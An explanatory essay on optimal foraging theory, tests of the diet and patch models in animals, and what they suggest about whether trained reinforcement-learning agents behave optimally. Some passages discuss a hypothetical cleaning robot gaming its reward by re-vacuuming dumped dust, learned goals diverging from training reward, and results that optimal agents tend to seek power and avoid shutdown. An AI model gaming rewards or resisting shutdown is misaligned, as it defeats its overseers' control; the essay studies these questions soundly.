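# When optimality models predict the behavior of learned agents and when they fail

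## What an optimality model assumes about the agent it describes

An optimality model predicts what an agent will do by working out what would be best for it to do. Economists build such models of firms and shoppers, and biologists build them of animals. The best-known models in biology come from optimal foraging theory, which concerns how animals search for food. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, traces the theory to two 1966 articles, one by Emlen and one by MacArthur and Pianka. More recently, AI researchers have applied the same kind of reasoning to machines that learn, and some have used it to predict that capable AI agents will tend to seek power. How much weight that prediction deserves depends partly on how often real agents do what optimality models predict.

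### Choices, currency and constraints

*Foraging Theory* (Stephens 1990) divides the assumptions of an optimality model into three groups. Decision assumptions specify the choices open to the agent. A currency assumption specifies the quantity the agent maximizes. Constraint assumptions specify the limits on the agent's choices and their payoffs, including limits on what the agent can know.

Suppose a commuter can go to work by bus or train. The train always takes 40 minutes. The bus takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth, so it averages 36. If the currency is average travel time, the model predicts the bus. If work starts 45 minutes after the commuter leaves home, and the currency is the chance of arriving on time, the model predicts the train. Both predictions rest on the constraint that the commuter can't tell in the morning which kind of day it is. With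 a reliable traffic report, the best plan under the first currency is to take the bus on clear days and the train on bad ones, for an average of 32 minutes.

Suppose an observer assumes that the currency is average time and predicts that the commuter will take the bus, but the commuter takes the train every day. The observer doesn't know why the prediction failed. The commuter may care about punctuality, or may know something about the bus that the observer doesn't, and in either case could still be optimizing. Or the commuter may take the train out of habit, without optimizing anything.

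Pyke's introductory example for animals is a hummingbird drinking from a flower. Nectar comes more slowly as the bird drains the flower, but flying to a fresh one takes time. The decision is how long to stay, and the currency is the rate of energy intake. Stephens lists the constraints for models of this type: the forager can't travel and feed at the same time, it meets patches of food one after another at random, and it is "completely informed", which means that it knows the average richness of the habitat, recognizes each type of patch on sight, and has nothing to learn. Solving the model gives the marginal value theorem, a result about when a forager should leave a patch. Real hummingbirds don't have complete information, but biologists start with this assumption because it makes the problem solvable, and relax it in later models.

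### Why anyone expects real behavior to match

Natural selection is the reason to expect optimal behavior from animals. Individuals differ in how they forage, their offspring inherit some of these differences, and better foragers leave more offspring. Over enough generations, the population should move toward the best behavior available. Pyke writes that optimal foraging theory assumes this process has gone far enough to maximize fitness, an individual's ability to contribute to the next generation, though he grants that evolution may still be approaching that maximum.

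Fitness is very hard to measure. Pyke points out that it is hard even to imagine an experiment that varied how long foragers stayed in patches and measured the effect on their fitness. So the modeler picks a currency to stand in for fitness, which adds a second assumption. Energy per minute is a reasonable currency for a nectar feeder that is doing little else at the time and faces no predators. It is a much worse one for an animal whose foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins.

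One working assumption biologists make in optimality models is the *phenotypic gambit*, which holds that genetics does not stop selection from reaching the best behavior. (A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behavior.) This assumption can fail. For instance, if the best phenotype requires two different versions of a gene, parents who both have that phenotype will still produce some offspring who lack it, so selection can never make the whole population alike. Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, argues that ignoring how genes map to traits can lead to qualitative as well as quantitative errors in predicting the course of evolution. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, defend the gambit as a starting point, with researchers improving the model if animals don't behave as it predicts.

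The phenotypic gambit concerns only selection. Most foraging animals also learn, and nothing about genes guarantees that learning will lead an individual to the best behavior within its lifetime. *Exposing the behavioral gambit* (Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau, 2013) introduced the term "behavioral gambit" for the assumption that it will. Frankenhuis and colleagues use "phenotypic gambit" more broadly, to cover developmental mechanisms as well as genes. The narrower sense is more useful for a comparison with machines, which have no genes but do learn.

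The reason to expect a machine to match an optimality model is its training. Engineers choose a numerical score, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system in whatever direction raises that score. After enough training, we would naturally expect its behavior to roughly match the highest-scoring strategy.

### The "as if" defense

Optimality models are usually defended on the grounds that they describe only behavior. A hummingbird doesn't do calculus, but the model assumes only that it behaves as if it had solved the problem, whatever happens inside it. Economists defend models of profit-maximizing firms the same way. Their stock example is an expert billiard player, whose shots a physicist could predict fairly well by solving equations the player has never seen. The physicist can expect this to work because a player whose shots didn't usually match the solutions wouldn't be an expert.

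In the solution to the patch model, the forager's rate of gain at the moment of leaving equals the average rate for the whole habitat. Stephens warns that this is a mathematical condition, not a rule for deciding when to leave. A bird could satisfy it by measuring and comparing the two rates, or by using a much cruder rule that happens to produce the right departure times. Frankenhuis and colleagues similarly say that the algorithms biologists use to compute optimal behavior are not meant to describe an animal's psychology.

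I think the defense is sound but limited, because a model that leaves out the process inside the agent gives no information about where that process will fail to match the optimum. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered starlings two options. One gave food half the time. The other gave food less often, but a signal right after the choice showed whether food was coming. The birds could not use this information, since the wait was ten seconds either way. They still chose the informative option 99.9% of the time, and their preference hardly changed when the experimenters reduced its chance of giving food to one in ten, so that the birds lost 80% of the food they could have had.

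Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the result by how the same preference would work in the wild. A predator that finds out early that its prey will escape can give up the chase, so it almost never spends time waiting for a certain failure, and a mechanism that ignores such time works well. They conclude that the experiment supports the optimality approach. It does help explain why starlings have this mechanism, but a prediction of the birds' choices in that cage based on food per minute alone would have been wrong nearly every time.

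### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. Its standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which biologists also use. Frankenhuis and colleagues explain it with a small bird trying to survive the winter. The *state* is the bird's energy reserve. The *actions* are the places where it could forage that day. The richest places are the most dangerous, because predators gather where birds do. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible reserve tomorrow, given today's reserve and the place chosen. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, here based on whether the bird survives the day.

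The *return* is the total reward from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much future rewards count. A reward of 10 that arrives ten steps later counts for about 9 if $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about 0.01 if $\gamma = 0.5$, in which case an agent that maximized return would more or less ignore it.

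A *policy* is a rule giving the agent's action in every state, and an *optimal policy* has the highest expected return for a given reward function. For the bird, an optimal policy might be to use the safe, poor site when reserves are high and to risk the rich one when they are low. On a problem this small, a biologist can compute the optimum exactly by working backward. She first finds the best action for each possible reserve on the last day of winter. She then does the same for each earlier day in turn, assuming the bird acts optimally on all the days that follow.

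This stops working when there are too many states to go through, as in chess or Go, or when nobody knows the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning handles both cases by letting the agent act, in a simulation or in the world, and improving its policy from what happens. Frankenhuis and colleagues acknowledge that this means giving up on finding exactly optimal policies, which they consider a minor loss when the approximation is good.

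In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, written $\theta$. The network takes in a description of the state $s$ and puts out a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for each action $a$. After the agent has acted for a while, the training program changes the weights slightly. One of the simplest rules is

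$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The last factor, the gradient, is the direction of change in the weights that most increases the probability of the action the agent just took. $G$ is the return that followed, $b$ is a baseline (roughly, the return the agent usually gets from the same state), and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Each step makes the action slightly more likely if it turned out better than usual and slightly less likely if it turned out worse. Training consists of many such steps.

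In this rule, the reward only sets the size and sign of each change to the weights. The rule works even if the network has no representation of reward. The changes come only from states the agent has visited, and each one starts from the current weights. Training can therefore settle on a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would earn far more reward.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

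Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot by giving it one point for every gram of dust its sensor registers. That score is the *training reward*.

The *optimal policy* is whatever behavior earns the most points. For a robot that earns points by vacuuming up dust, that probably isn't cleaning, because the robot can keep scoring forever by tipping out its bag and vacuuming up the same dust again.

The *trained policy* is what the robot does after training. It may sweep the floor in neat rows because it never discovered the trick with the bag.

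The *learned goal* is the outcome, if any, that the trained network itself represents and pursues. It might be points, a clean floor, or a full bag. The network might also have no learned goal, only habits that suit rooms like the ones it trained in. All of these robots could sweep the training rooms in the same neat rows, so the engineers couldn't tell which one they had built by watching it there.

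*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses a bottle cap to illustrate that an optimized object can have no goal. People have optimized bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap doesn't optimize for anything. Most image classifiers are like this too. However, a trained network could run an optimization process of its own. The learning algorithm and the network would then both be optimizers, possibly with different objectives. The paper treats when training produces such a network, and what the network's objective would be, as open questions.

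Researchers can now try to measure the difference between training reward and learned goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that optimizes for what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever assigns the score. Changing a reward-seeker's beliefs about the grader should therefore change its behavior. But a model taught that the grader prefers one style of code might switch to that style either to satisfy the grader or because it inferred that the user likes the style too. To separate these explanations, the researchers instill contrasting beliefs, in which the grader prefers one thing and the user another, and see which preference the model follows.

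The same distinctions apply to animals. Selection favors fitness, but a starling does not pursue the long-term growth rate of its lineage. According to Frankenhuis and colleagues, its nervous system rewards behavior that tended to lead to adaptive outcomes. They cite simulations suggesting that the best reward system for an agent is sensitive to the agent's limitations and to the environments it is likely to meet. The parallel with machines is loose, because a bird inherits much of its reward system while a network starts without one. Still, in both cases the quantity that shaped the agent can differ from what the agent pursues.

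Even if engineers trained a system on a reward, it is a separate empirical claim that the system wants that reward, and another that it will do whatever earns the most of it. Either claim could be false of the cleaning robot.

### The prediction at stake

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Optimal agents would then tend to seek power and avoid shutdown, and the worry is that trained agents may do the same. The question is whether this inference from optimal agents to trained agents is sound.

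Turner and colleagues say that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They still expect their main conclusions to hold for learned policies, partly because researchers keep working to bring those policies closer to the optimum.

Animals are useful evidence on whether agents do what would be best, because they too come from an optimizing process that nobody expects to have finished, and biologists have spent decades calculating what animals should do and checking whether they do it. Animals and learned agents differ in important ways, since selection acts on genes over many generations and leaves much of the rest to learning, while gradient updates act directly on the weights that produce the behavior. But in both cases, researchers predict what the agent will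 do from what would be best. Pyke's summary of foraging theory's first fifty years is that its qualitative predictions have succeeded and its quantitative ones have done less well.

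## Two foraging models and how well they predicted animals

Much of the evidence for that verdict comes from tests of the patch model, used in the hummingbird example, and the diet model, which predicts which foods an animal should accept. Both assume the same currency, the long-term average rate of energy intake. Stephens considered them the only two foraging models that biologists had studied widely enough by 1990 to judge in general terms.

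### Deciding what to eat

Suppose a bird hunts two kinds of insect, a better one and a poorer one. Each better insect supplies $E_1$ units of energy and takes $h_1$ seconds to catch and eat, called its handling time. The bird meets $a_1$ of them per second of searching, and it can't search while it is handling an insect. The corresponding numbers for the poorer insect are $E_2$, $h_2$ and $a_2$. The bird always eats the better insects it meets, and the model is used to predict whether it should also eat the poorer ones.

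If the bird ignores them, each second of searching brings in $a_1E_1$ units of energy on average and leads to $a_1h_1$ seconds of handling. Its average rate of intake is therefore

$$R_{\text{better only}} = \frac{a_1E_1}{1 + a_1h_1}.$$

If it eats both kinds, the poorer insects add both energy and handling time:

$$R_{\text{both}} = \frac{a_1E_1 + a_2E_2}{1 + a_1h_1 + a_2h_2}.$$

Cross-multiplying and cancelling the terms common to both sides shows that eating both kinds pays better only if

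$$\frac{E_2}{h_2} > \frac{a_1E_1}{1 + a_1h_1}.$$

The left side is the energy the bird gets per second of handling a poorer insect, called the insect's *profitability*. The right side is the energy it gets per second, on average, by ignoring poorer insects and looking for better ones. So the bird should eat the poorer insect only if that yields more energy per second than moving on.

Let $E_1 = 10$, $h_1 = 2$, $E_2 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$. A poorer insect then yields 1.5 units per second of handling. If the bird meets a better insect once every ten seconds of searching ($a_1 = 0.1$), ignoring the poorer ones gives it only 0.83 units per second, so it should eat them. If it meets a better insect every two seconds ($a_1 = 0.5$), ignoring the poorer ones gives it 2.5, so it should skip them. The two options give equal rates when $a_1 = 1.5/7$, or about 0.21 better insects per second.

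The condition doesn't depend on the abundance of the poorer insect, $a_2$, because the bird only faces the choice once it has met a poorer insect, and by then it doesn't matter how many others there are. But a bird that wrongly eats poorer insects loses more when they are common. With $a_1 = 0.5$, eating every poorer insect cuts the bird's intake from 2.5 to 2.17 units per second if it meets one every two seconds, and to 1.67 if it meets five per second.

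The model also predicts that the bird will eat either all of the poorer insects it meets or none of them. The rate from a mixed diet is a weighted average of the rate the bird gets from better insects alone and the profitability of the poorer insect. If eating a few poorer insects raises this average, eating more raises it further, so eating only some of them can't be best unless the two rates are equal. As better insects become more common, the bird should therefore eat every poorer insect it meets until $a_1$ reaches 0.21, and none after that.

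### Great tits at a conveyor belt

In *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977) tested the model on five captive great tits, which are small European songbirds. They presented the birds with profitable and unprofitable prey, both made from mealworms, on a moving belt. The belt let them control how often each kind came past, which would be almost impossible in the wild.

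When both kinds of food were scarce, the birds took whatever came. When the profitable kind became common enough, they ignored the unprofitable kind. The model had predicted both results, as well as the surprising finding that the abundance of the unprofitable kind made no difference. But the birds didn't become selective in a single step. Krebs and colleagues suggested that they were spending time sampling to find out how common and profitable each kind was.

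*Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?* (Berec, Krivan and Berec, 2003) later repeated the test with the prey in random order, so the birds couldn't predict what was coming next. It used four encounter rates, some below the predicted switching point and some above. The birds ate the more profitable prey 95% of the time they met it, close to the 100% the model predicts. In 77% of cases below the switching point, their consumption of the poorer prey was statistically indistinguishable from eating every one. In 67% of cases above it, consumption differed significantly from eating every one.

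That last figure supports the model less than it may seem to. The model predicts that above the switching point a bird will eat none of the poorer prey, but the figure counts any case that differed from eating every one. A third of the cases failed even this easier test, and no bird ever stopped eating the poorer prey completely.

Biologists call this in-between behavior a *partial preference*. According to Stephens, experiments had consistently rejected the diet model's all-or-nothing prediction by 1990. The model's other predictions did better. In a tabulation by Gray, a severe critic of optimality models, over 75% of the relevant studies found that animals prefer the more profitable prey. The prediction that the abundance of the poorer prey makes no difference got mixed results, though Stephens thought the better studies tended to support it.

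An animal that forages almost optimally can show a partial preference for many reasons. It might be sampling, as Krebs and colleagues proposed. Lima, Mitchell and Roth, in *Predators feeding on behaviourally responsive prey*, list difficulty in telling the prey types apart, as well as nutrients or toxins that make a mixed diet better than a pure one. The animal might also be slightly inconsistent. Stephens points out that the all-or-nothing prediction disappears once a model lets choices vary at all. For example, if a bird's estimate of $a_1$ varies between slightly too high and slightly too low, then near the switching point it will sometimes accept the poorer insect and sometimes refuse it, so its average behavior will change gradually.

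Such mistakes also reduce intake very little near the switching point. In the worked example, if the bird meets each kind of insect once every four seconds of searching ($a_1 = a_2 = 0.25$), it should ignore the poorer kind, but eating half of those it meets lowers its intake by only 1.4%, and eating all of them lowers it by 2.5%. If it meets each kind once per second, eating all of the poorer ones lowers its intake by 22%. A bird under pressure to eat well therefore has a strong reason to be selective when better prey is very common, but hardly any reason to switch at exactly the predicted point.

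### Prey that can get away

In 2001 Sih and Christensen reviewed tests of the diet model to see when it works. The biggest difference they found was between immobile prey, such as mealworms on a belt, and mobile prey. Lima and colleagues summarize the review as showing that the model explains at least the basics of what many predators eat, but perhaps not when the prey can move.

*Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* recounts two explanations that Sih and Christensen offered. One is that researchers often measured handling time from the moment of capture and left out the chase, which can change the prediction a lot. If the better insect in the worked example takes three seconds to chase as well as two to eat, $h_1$ is 5, and the bird should keep eating the poorer insect until it meets better ones 0.6 times per second. An observer who timed only the eating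 would expect the switch at 0.21 times per second, and would wrongly conclude that an optimal bird was eating too much poor food.

Their other explanation is that the stomach contents of a predator of mobile prey depend more on which prey are easy to catch than on which it would choose. The diet model predicts only which prey the predator will attack after meeting them, so it can be right about those choices and wrong about the diet. Stephens gives a similar reason for watching animals forage instead of examining their stomachs.

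Individual studies fit this pattern. In an experiment by Elner and Hughes, described in *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour*, shore crabs with unlimited mussels chose sizes close to the one the model predicted was best. When those sizes ran out, the crabs moved on to less valuable mussels, both larger and smaller. *Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer Sphecius convallis Patton* reports evidence that wasps choose cicadas by size, with large wasps taking large cicadas more often than chance would predict. Cicadas can fly, but they generally rely on camouflage, and the wasps could easily outmaneuver them. By contrast, *Diet choice of a predator in the wild* found no support for the diet model in spiders that hunt pollinators. Simple traits of the prey explained the spiders' decisions better than the model did. Hoverflies and solitary bees tended to avoid the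 spiders early on, and bumblebees often resisted the final strike.

Prey can also respond to the predator's choices. In Lima and colleagues' model, prey become more watchful as the predator attacks their kind more often, so concentrating on the better kind makes it harder to catch and lowers the payoff from specializing. If the predator meets prey one at a time, this mainly raises the point at which it should drop the poorer kind. If it meets them in mixed pairs and can attack only one of the two, the optimal behavior can be a partial preference, which violates the simple model's all-or-nothing rule.

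### Deciding when to leave

In the patch model, let $g(t)$ be the total energy the forager gets from a patch after staying for time $t$. This total rises steeply at first and then more slowly as the food runs down. Let $T$ be the time it takes to travel to a fresh patch. If all patches are alike, each round of travelling and feeding takes $T + t$ and yields $g(t)$, so the average rate is

$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T + t}.$$

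The best $t$ is where the slope of $R$ is zero. By the quotient rule this happens when $g'(t)(T + t) = g(t)$, or

$$g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T + t}.$$

The left side is the forager's current rate of intake in the patch, and the right side is its average rate over the whole round, including travel. Staying raises the average while the current rate is above it and lowers the average once the current rate falls below it, so the forager should leave when the two rates are equal. Charnov worked out this result, called the marginal value theorem, in the early 1970s.

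For a worked example, let the intake rate start at 1 unit per step and decay as $e^{-0.01n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps spent in the patch. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, used the same rate of decay in a task for artificial agents, whose trips between patches averaged about 58 steps. Treating time as continuous, the total intake from a patch is

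$$g(t) = 100\left(1 - e^{-0.01t}\right),$$

and the theorem's condition simplifies to

$$e^{0.01t} = 1 + 0.01T + 0.01t.$$

There is no simple formula for $t$, but it is easy to find numerically. With 50 steps of travel, the forager should leave after about 86 steps in the patch, when its intake rate has fallen to 0.42. Doubling the travel time to 100 steps lengthens the best stay by only about a third, to about 115 steps, when the rate has fallen to 0.32. The longer trip lowers the average rate for the whole habitat, so the forager should deplete the patch further before leaving.

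The theorem also covers habitats where some patches are richer than others. The forager should leave every patch when its intake rate there falls to the average for the habitat. In this example, a patch that starts out twice as rich takes about 69 steps longer to fall to that rate, so the forager should stay that much longer.

### How much a mistake costs

The theorem gives an exact leaving time, but a forager that leaves a fair amount earlier or later loses very little intake. With 50 steps of travel, the average intake for different lengths of stay is as follows.

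| Steps in patch | Energy from patch | Average per step, with travel | Loss compared with best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 34.9 | 0.376 | 11.4% |
| 62 | 46.2 | 0.413 | 2.7% |
| 86 | 57.7 | 0.424 | none |
| 110 | 66.7 | 0.417 | 1.7% |
| 130 | 72.7 | 0.404 | 4.7% |
| 172 | 82.1 | 0.370 | 12.8% |

Staying 110 steps instead of 86 is 28% too long, but it reduces intake by less than 2%. Any stay between about 56 and 131 steps yields at least 95% of the maximum intake. This is a *flat optimum*, meaning that choices near the best one are almost as good.

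The same animal can look like a poor optimizer or a very good one, depending on whether an experiment measures how long it stays in a patch or how much it eats. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* shows both results. It computed the intake from every combination of stays in two patches, then plotted the rats' actual stays. These generally fell in the region of high intake but were systematically longer than the stays that gave the highest intake.

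A flat optimum also weakens the pressure on the agent toward the exact best value. Selection can act on a 2% difference in intake if the difference persists long enough and affects survival or breeding, but other influences on behavior can easily outweigh it. An individual that learns from experience would need many visits to notice the difference, because the food it finds often varies by much more than 2% from one visit to the next.

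Flatness by itself predicts scatter on both sides of the optimum. The table shows a slight asymmetry: leaving 24 steps early loses 2.7%, while leaving 24 steps late loses only 1.7%. A forager with imprecise timing should therefore aim a little late. If its stays always missed its target by 24 steps, half of them early and half late, the best target would be about 91 steps instead of 86. Animals often miss the optimum by much more than this 5-step correction.

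### Tests of the patch model

Pyke describes two early experiments at Oxford whose results were in the predicted direction. Both used birds in aviaries with artificial patches of food. In one, published in 1974, the birds spent less time in each patch when the habitat as a whole was richer. In the other, published by Cowie in 1977, great tits stayed longer in each patch when travel between patches took longer.

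Cowie also compared the exact times. A model that counted only the energy in the food predicted shorter stays than he observed. A model that also counted the energy the birds spent on travelling and searching fitted far better, as the textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging* shows with his original graph. The worked example can illustrate why. If travelling and searching use the same energy per step, subtracting that energy lowers the average rate but doesn't change the best stay. If travelling uses 0.2 units more per step than searching, the best stay with 50 steps of travel rises from 86 steps to about 104.

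Results like these made biologists hopeful. In *Optimal foraging*, Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov (1977) concluded that the available data supported the simple models reasonably well, and they were optimistic about the approach. By 1986, Stephens and Krebs could tabulate 125 studies of the diet and patch models, but they found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits. Stephens adds that about 64% of the studies weren't designed to test quantitative predictions, so a fairer count is 11 out of roughly 45, still only about a quarter. That count also relies on the original authors' interpretations of their results.

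The effect of travel time, on the other hand, held almost everywhere. Stephens knew of only two exceptions, one in which travel time had no effect on how long animals stayed and one in which the effect persisted when it shouldn't have. He thought the effect might be the most general empirical trend to come out of modeling in behavioral and evolutionary ecology since the late 1960s.

*State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) is the most informative survey of exact leaving times. In 23 of the 26 studies Nonacs counted, the animals' leaving times differed from the theorem's predictions. The animals mostly stayed too long in 19 of those studies, mostly left too early in two, and erred both ways about equally in the other two. In another seven studies, the behavior couldn't have matched the theorem's exact predictions, but Nonacs couldn't tell whether the animals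 had stayed too long or left too early.

If errors were equally likely in either direction, 19 or more of the 21 studies with a clear lean would lean toward overstaying only about once in 9,000 times. This calculation assumes the studies are independent. They aren't quite, since several used the same species and some came from the same researchers, but the result is lopsided enough that this hardly matters. Nonacs concluded that the theorem must be missing something fundamental. He pointed to predators, and to differences in hunger and energy reserves between animals, which would make a different currency more appropriate.

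The survey is less informative about how large the errors were. Bluegill sunfish stayed between 4% and 157% longer than predicted on average, depending on the conditions. But Nonacs also counted horned lizards whose average was close to the prediction and only slightly too long, and guinea pigs that matched the prediction in 12 trials and overstayed in six. He didn't check the calculations in the original studies. The two exceptions on the other side were small too: bumblebee queens that left slightly early, by an amount that wasn't statistically significant, and male dung flies that ended copulation 14% too soon. (The theorem applies to mating as well, with a female as the patch.)

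Cowie's experiment is one of the 19. Nonacs lists its stays as variable, with longer ones more common than the theorem predicts, while Pyke cites the same experiment for its good quantitative agreement with the model. They may be comparing the birds with different versions of the model, since the version that includes the energy the birds use predicts longer stays than the version that leaves it out. The average stay can also match the prediction well even if individual stays vary widely.

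Some results from the seven studies with no clear direction are a bigger problem for the theorem than stays of the wrong length. Tree sparrows spent about equal time in patches of five different qualities, when they should have stayed longer in the better ones. Starlings stayed longer if their last trip had been long, even though only the average trip should matter. In a study that Nonacs counted as mixed, great tits left rich patches too soon and poor ones too late, so they responded too little to patch quality. Travel time reliably changed behavior in the predicted direction, but patch quality didn't always do so.

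### Recent experiments

More recent studies have mostly found the same pattern. Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, built two arenas joined by a corridor and held rats in the corridor for either 5 or 30 seconds whenever they switched arenas. Food arrived more slowly the longer a rat stayed in an arena. The optimal stay was 89 seconds with the short delay and 147 seconds with the long one. The rats stayed longer when the delay was longer, but on average they overstayed in every condition. Their first visits in a session were near or below the optimum, but later visits grew longer, reaching nearly twice the optimum in some conditions. The experiment used only four rats, though they made 578 visits in total.

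Overstaying isn't universal, however. *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* found that rats in a large, genetically varied sample stayed too long when travel delays were short but left too early when delays were long. The rats stayed longer when travel took longer, but they didn't adjust enough. In the worked example, a forager that always stayed between 95 and 105 steps would overstay when travel took 50 steps and leave too early when it took 100. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* compared people and gerbils on the same kind of task and found that only people overstayed, even though the experimenters had told them beforehand that searching exhaustively would hurt their performance.

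Averages also hide how much an individual varies. The theorem says that a forager facing the same patch in the same habitat should leave at the same time on every visit. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (Scholey, Apps and Humphries, 2026) reanalyzed data from two groups of people (39 and 29) and eight rats, and found that individuals left at widely varying times under identical conditions. A model in which the forager chooses at random whether to leave, with a probability that rises as the reward falls, could account for the spread. The diet model's all-or-nothing rule fails in a similar way. In both cases the optimum is a sharp switch, but the animal's chance of switching changes gradually.

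### Why the direction is easier to predict

The models predict directions better than amounts partly because the direction often stays the same when the model changes. In the worked example with no extra penalty for travel, doubling the trip from 50 to 100 steps moves the best stay from 86 to 115 steps. If each step of travel carries an extra penalty of 0.2 units, the same change moves it from 104 to about 147. A biologist who used the wrong version would get every number wrong but would still correctly predict that longer trips mean longer stays. Stephens cites an argument by McNamara that any model of a rate-maximizing forager will predict this effect. In contrast, the diet model's all-or-nothing rule fails if the animal's choices are even slightly inconsistent.

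Stephens finds this somewhat encouraging, because the predictions that did well are the ones theorists would have expected to be robust. But he concedes that many models that favor getting more food in less time would predict the same trends, so the trends can't show that animals maximize their average rate of intake. He concludes only that foragers "act economically".

Gray made a harsher version of this criticism, arguing that a preference for profitable prey is too obvious to count as a success. Schoener, who reviewed the same field more favorably, replied that it hadn't been obvious before foraging theory, when ecologists mainly argued about whether animals were selective at all. Schoener seems right about the history, but Gray still has a point about how much the result proves, because an animal could prefer profitable prey without eating anything close to the best possible diet. The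 finding that great tits ignored the abundance of poor prey is harder to dismiss as obvious, since few people would have guessed it without the model.

The tendency to overstay is useful for prediction even without an explanation. If the theorem predicts a stay of 86 steps for a new species, past results give reason to expect an average stay somewhat above 86, and a longer one if travel takes longer. They give much less reason to expect any particular number, or to expect the animal to leave at the same moment each time. Pyke reports that reasonable revisions to the models have generally brought their predictions much closer to what animals do, although a revision made after seeing the data is weaker evidence than a prediction made before.

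## When the model has the wrong objective

One explanation for overstaying is that the animals are maximizing something other than energy per minute. A biologist who assumes the wrong currency (a *currency error*) will compute the wrong optimum, and an animal that optimizes perfectly will seem to make the same mistake repeatedly.

If a model uses the wrong currency, its predictions should miss in a consistent direction, as they do in tests of the marginal value theorem, and substituting the right currency should eliminate the errors. It is hard to identify the right currency without just picking whichever one fits the behavior. This is much easier for trained machines than for animals, because engineers write down the objective before training starts.

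### Predators, hunger and mates

After his survey of 26 studies, Nonacs ran simulations to test whether overstaying could be the best policy for an animal with more to worry about than food. In his simulated habitat, each patch has 20 hiding places, and 12, 8 or 4 of them contain prey when the forager arrives. The forager searches one place at random per step. Each prey item supplies 5 units of energy, and each step uses 1.

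A predator may be lying in wait in the patch. The chance that it kills the forager is 10% on the first step and falls by about 18% with each further step, because a forager that has survived for a while is probably in a patch with no predator. Moving to a new patch uses an extra unit of energy, carries a 5% risk of death, and resets the predation risk to 10%.

With these numbers, a forager that leaves after ten steps has about a 42% chance of dying on the way to the next patch or in its first ten steps there, compared with about 6% if it stays for another ten steps. The old patch may have hardly any food left, but a forager with good reserves can live on them while it waits.

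Nonacs worked backward to compute the best policy for every combination of energy reserves, remaining prey and danger, under each of three goals. The goals were surviving as long as possible, collecting as much food as possible for offspring, and mating as often as possible. In the mating version, each patch also contained four potential mates, so a patch with little food could still be worth searching. He then simulated 20,000 foragers using the best policy and another 20,000 using the marginal value theorem. The table shows how well the foragers using the theorem did, as a percentage of what the best policy achieved.

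| Conditions | Survival | Food for offspring | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger falls the longer the forager stays | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| Danger in the patch is constant | 78% | 96% | 84% |
| Conditions close to the theorem's assumptions | 98% | 99% | 91% |

Under every set of conditions he tried, the best policy kept the forager in one or more types of patch for at least as long as the theorem predicts, and usually longer. The most important factor was whether staying made the forager safer, not how dangerous the habitat was overall. If the predator moves around as much as the forager does, staying put is no protection, and the theorem's predictions are much more accurate.

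How long foragers stayed also depended on hunger. Those with large reserves generally stayed longer because they were in less of a hurry to find food. Similarly, in one of the experiments in Nonacs's survey, blue jays that had eaten beforehand overstayed more. The simulated foragers also carried 15–25% less energy under the best policy than under the theorem, because they were giving up food for safety. A biologist who measured only food would have concluded that they were foraging badly.

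A model that includes predators can still fail if it combines danger and energy badly. Nonacs also tested a rule under which the forager leaves a patch when the ratio of danger to energy gained is worse than it can expect in a new patch. Where danger fell over time, this rule achieved only 32% of the best result for survival, 87% for offspring and 60% for mating.

Changing the currency can even reverse a prediction. When Nonacs raised the cost of travel, his simulated foragers stayed longer in medium patches, as the theorem predicts, but left rich patches slightly earlier if their goal was survival or mating. Longer trips have lengthened stays in nearly every experiment on real animals, so this reversal is probably either rare or too small to notice. Still, a directional prediction is safe only if it holds under every currency the animal might plausibly have.

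The simulations show that a sensible animal could overstay, and they explain why errors would tend toward staying too long. They don't show that any particular animal overstayed for this reason. Many of the animals in the survey were in laboratories and aviaries, with no predators to avoid. The explanation applies to them only if they kept using a policy that suits the wild. Nonacs also accepts that his approach can't replace the theorem's prediction with another general one. A biologist would have to find out what hunts the animal, how hungry it is, and what else it is doing while it feeds.

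### Starlings with chicks and ants with enemies

Sometimes the circumstances suggest a better currency. *Starlings exploiting patches* (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990) describes a field experiment that Kacelnik published in 1984. He trained parent starlings to collect mealworms for their young from a dispenser, and varied its distance from the nest. The birds had to wait longer for each successive mealworm, as in a patch that was running out of food.

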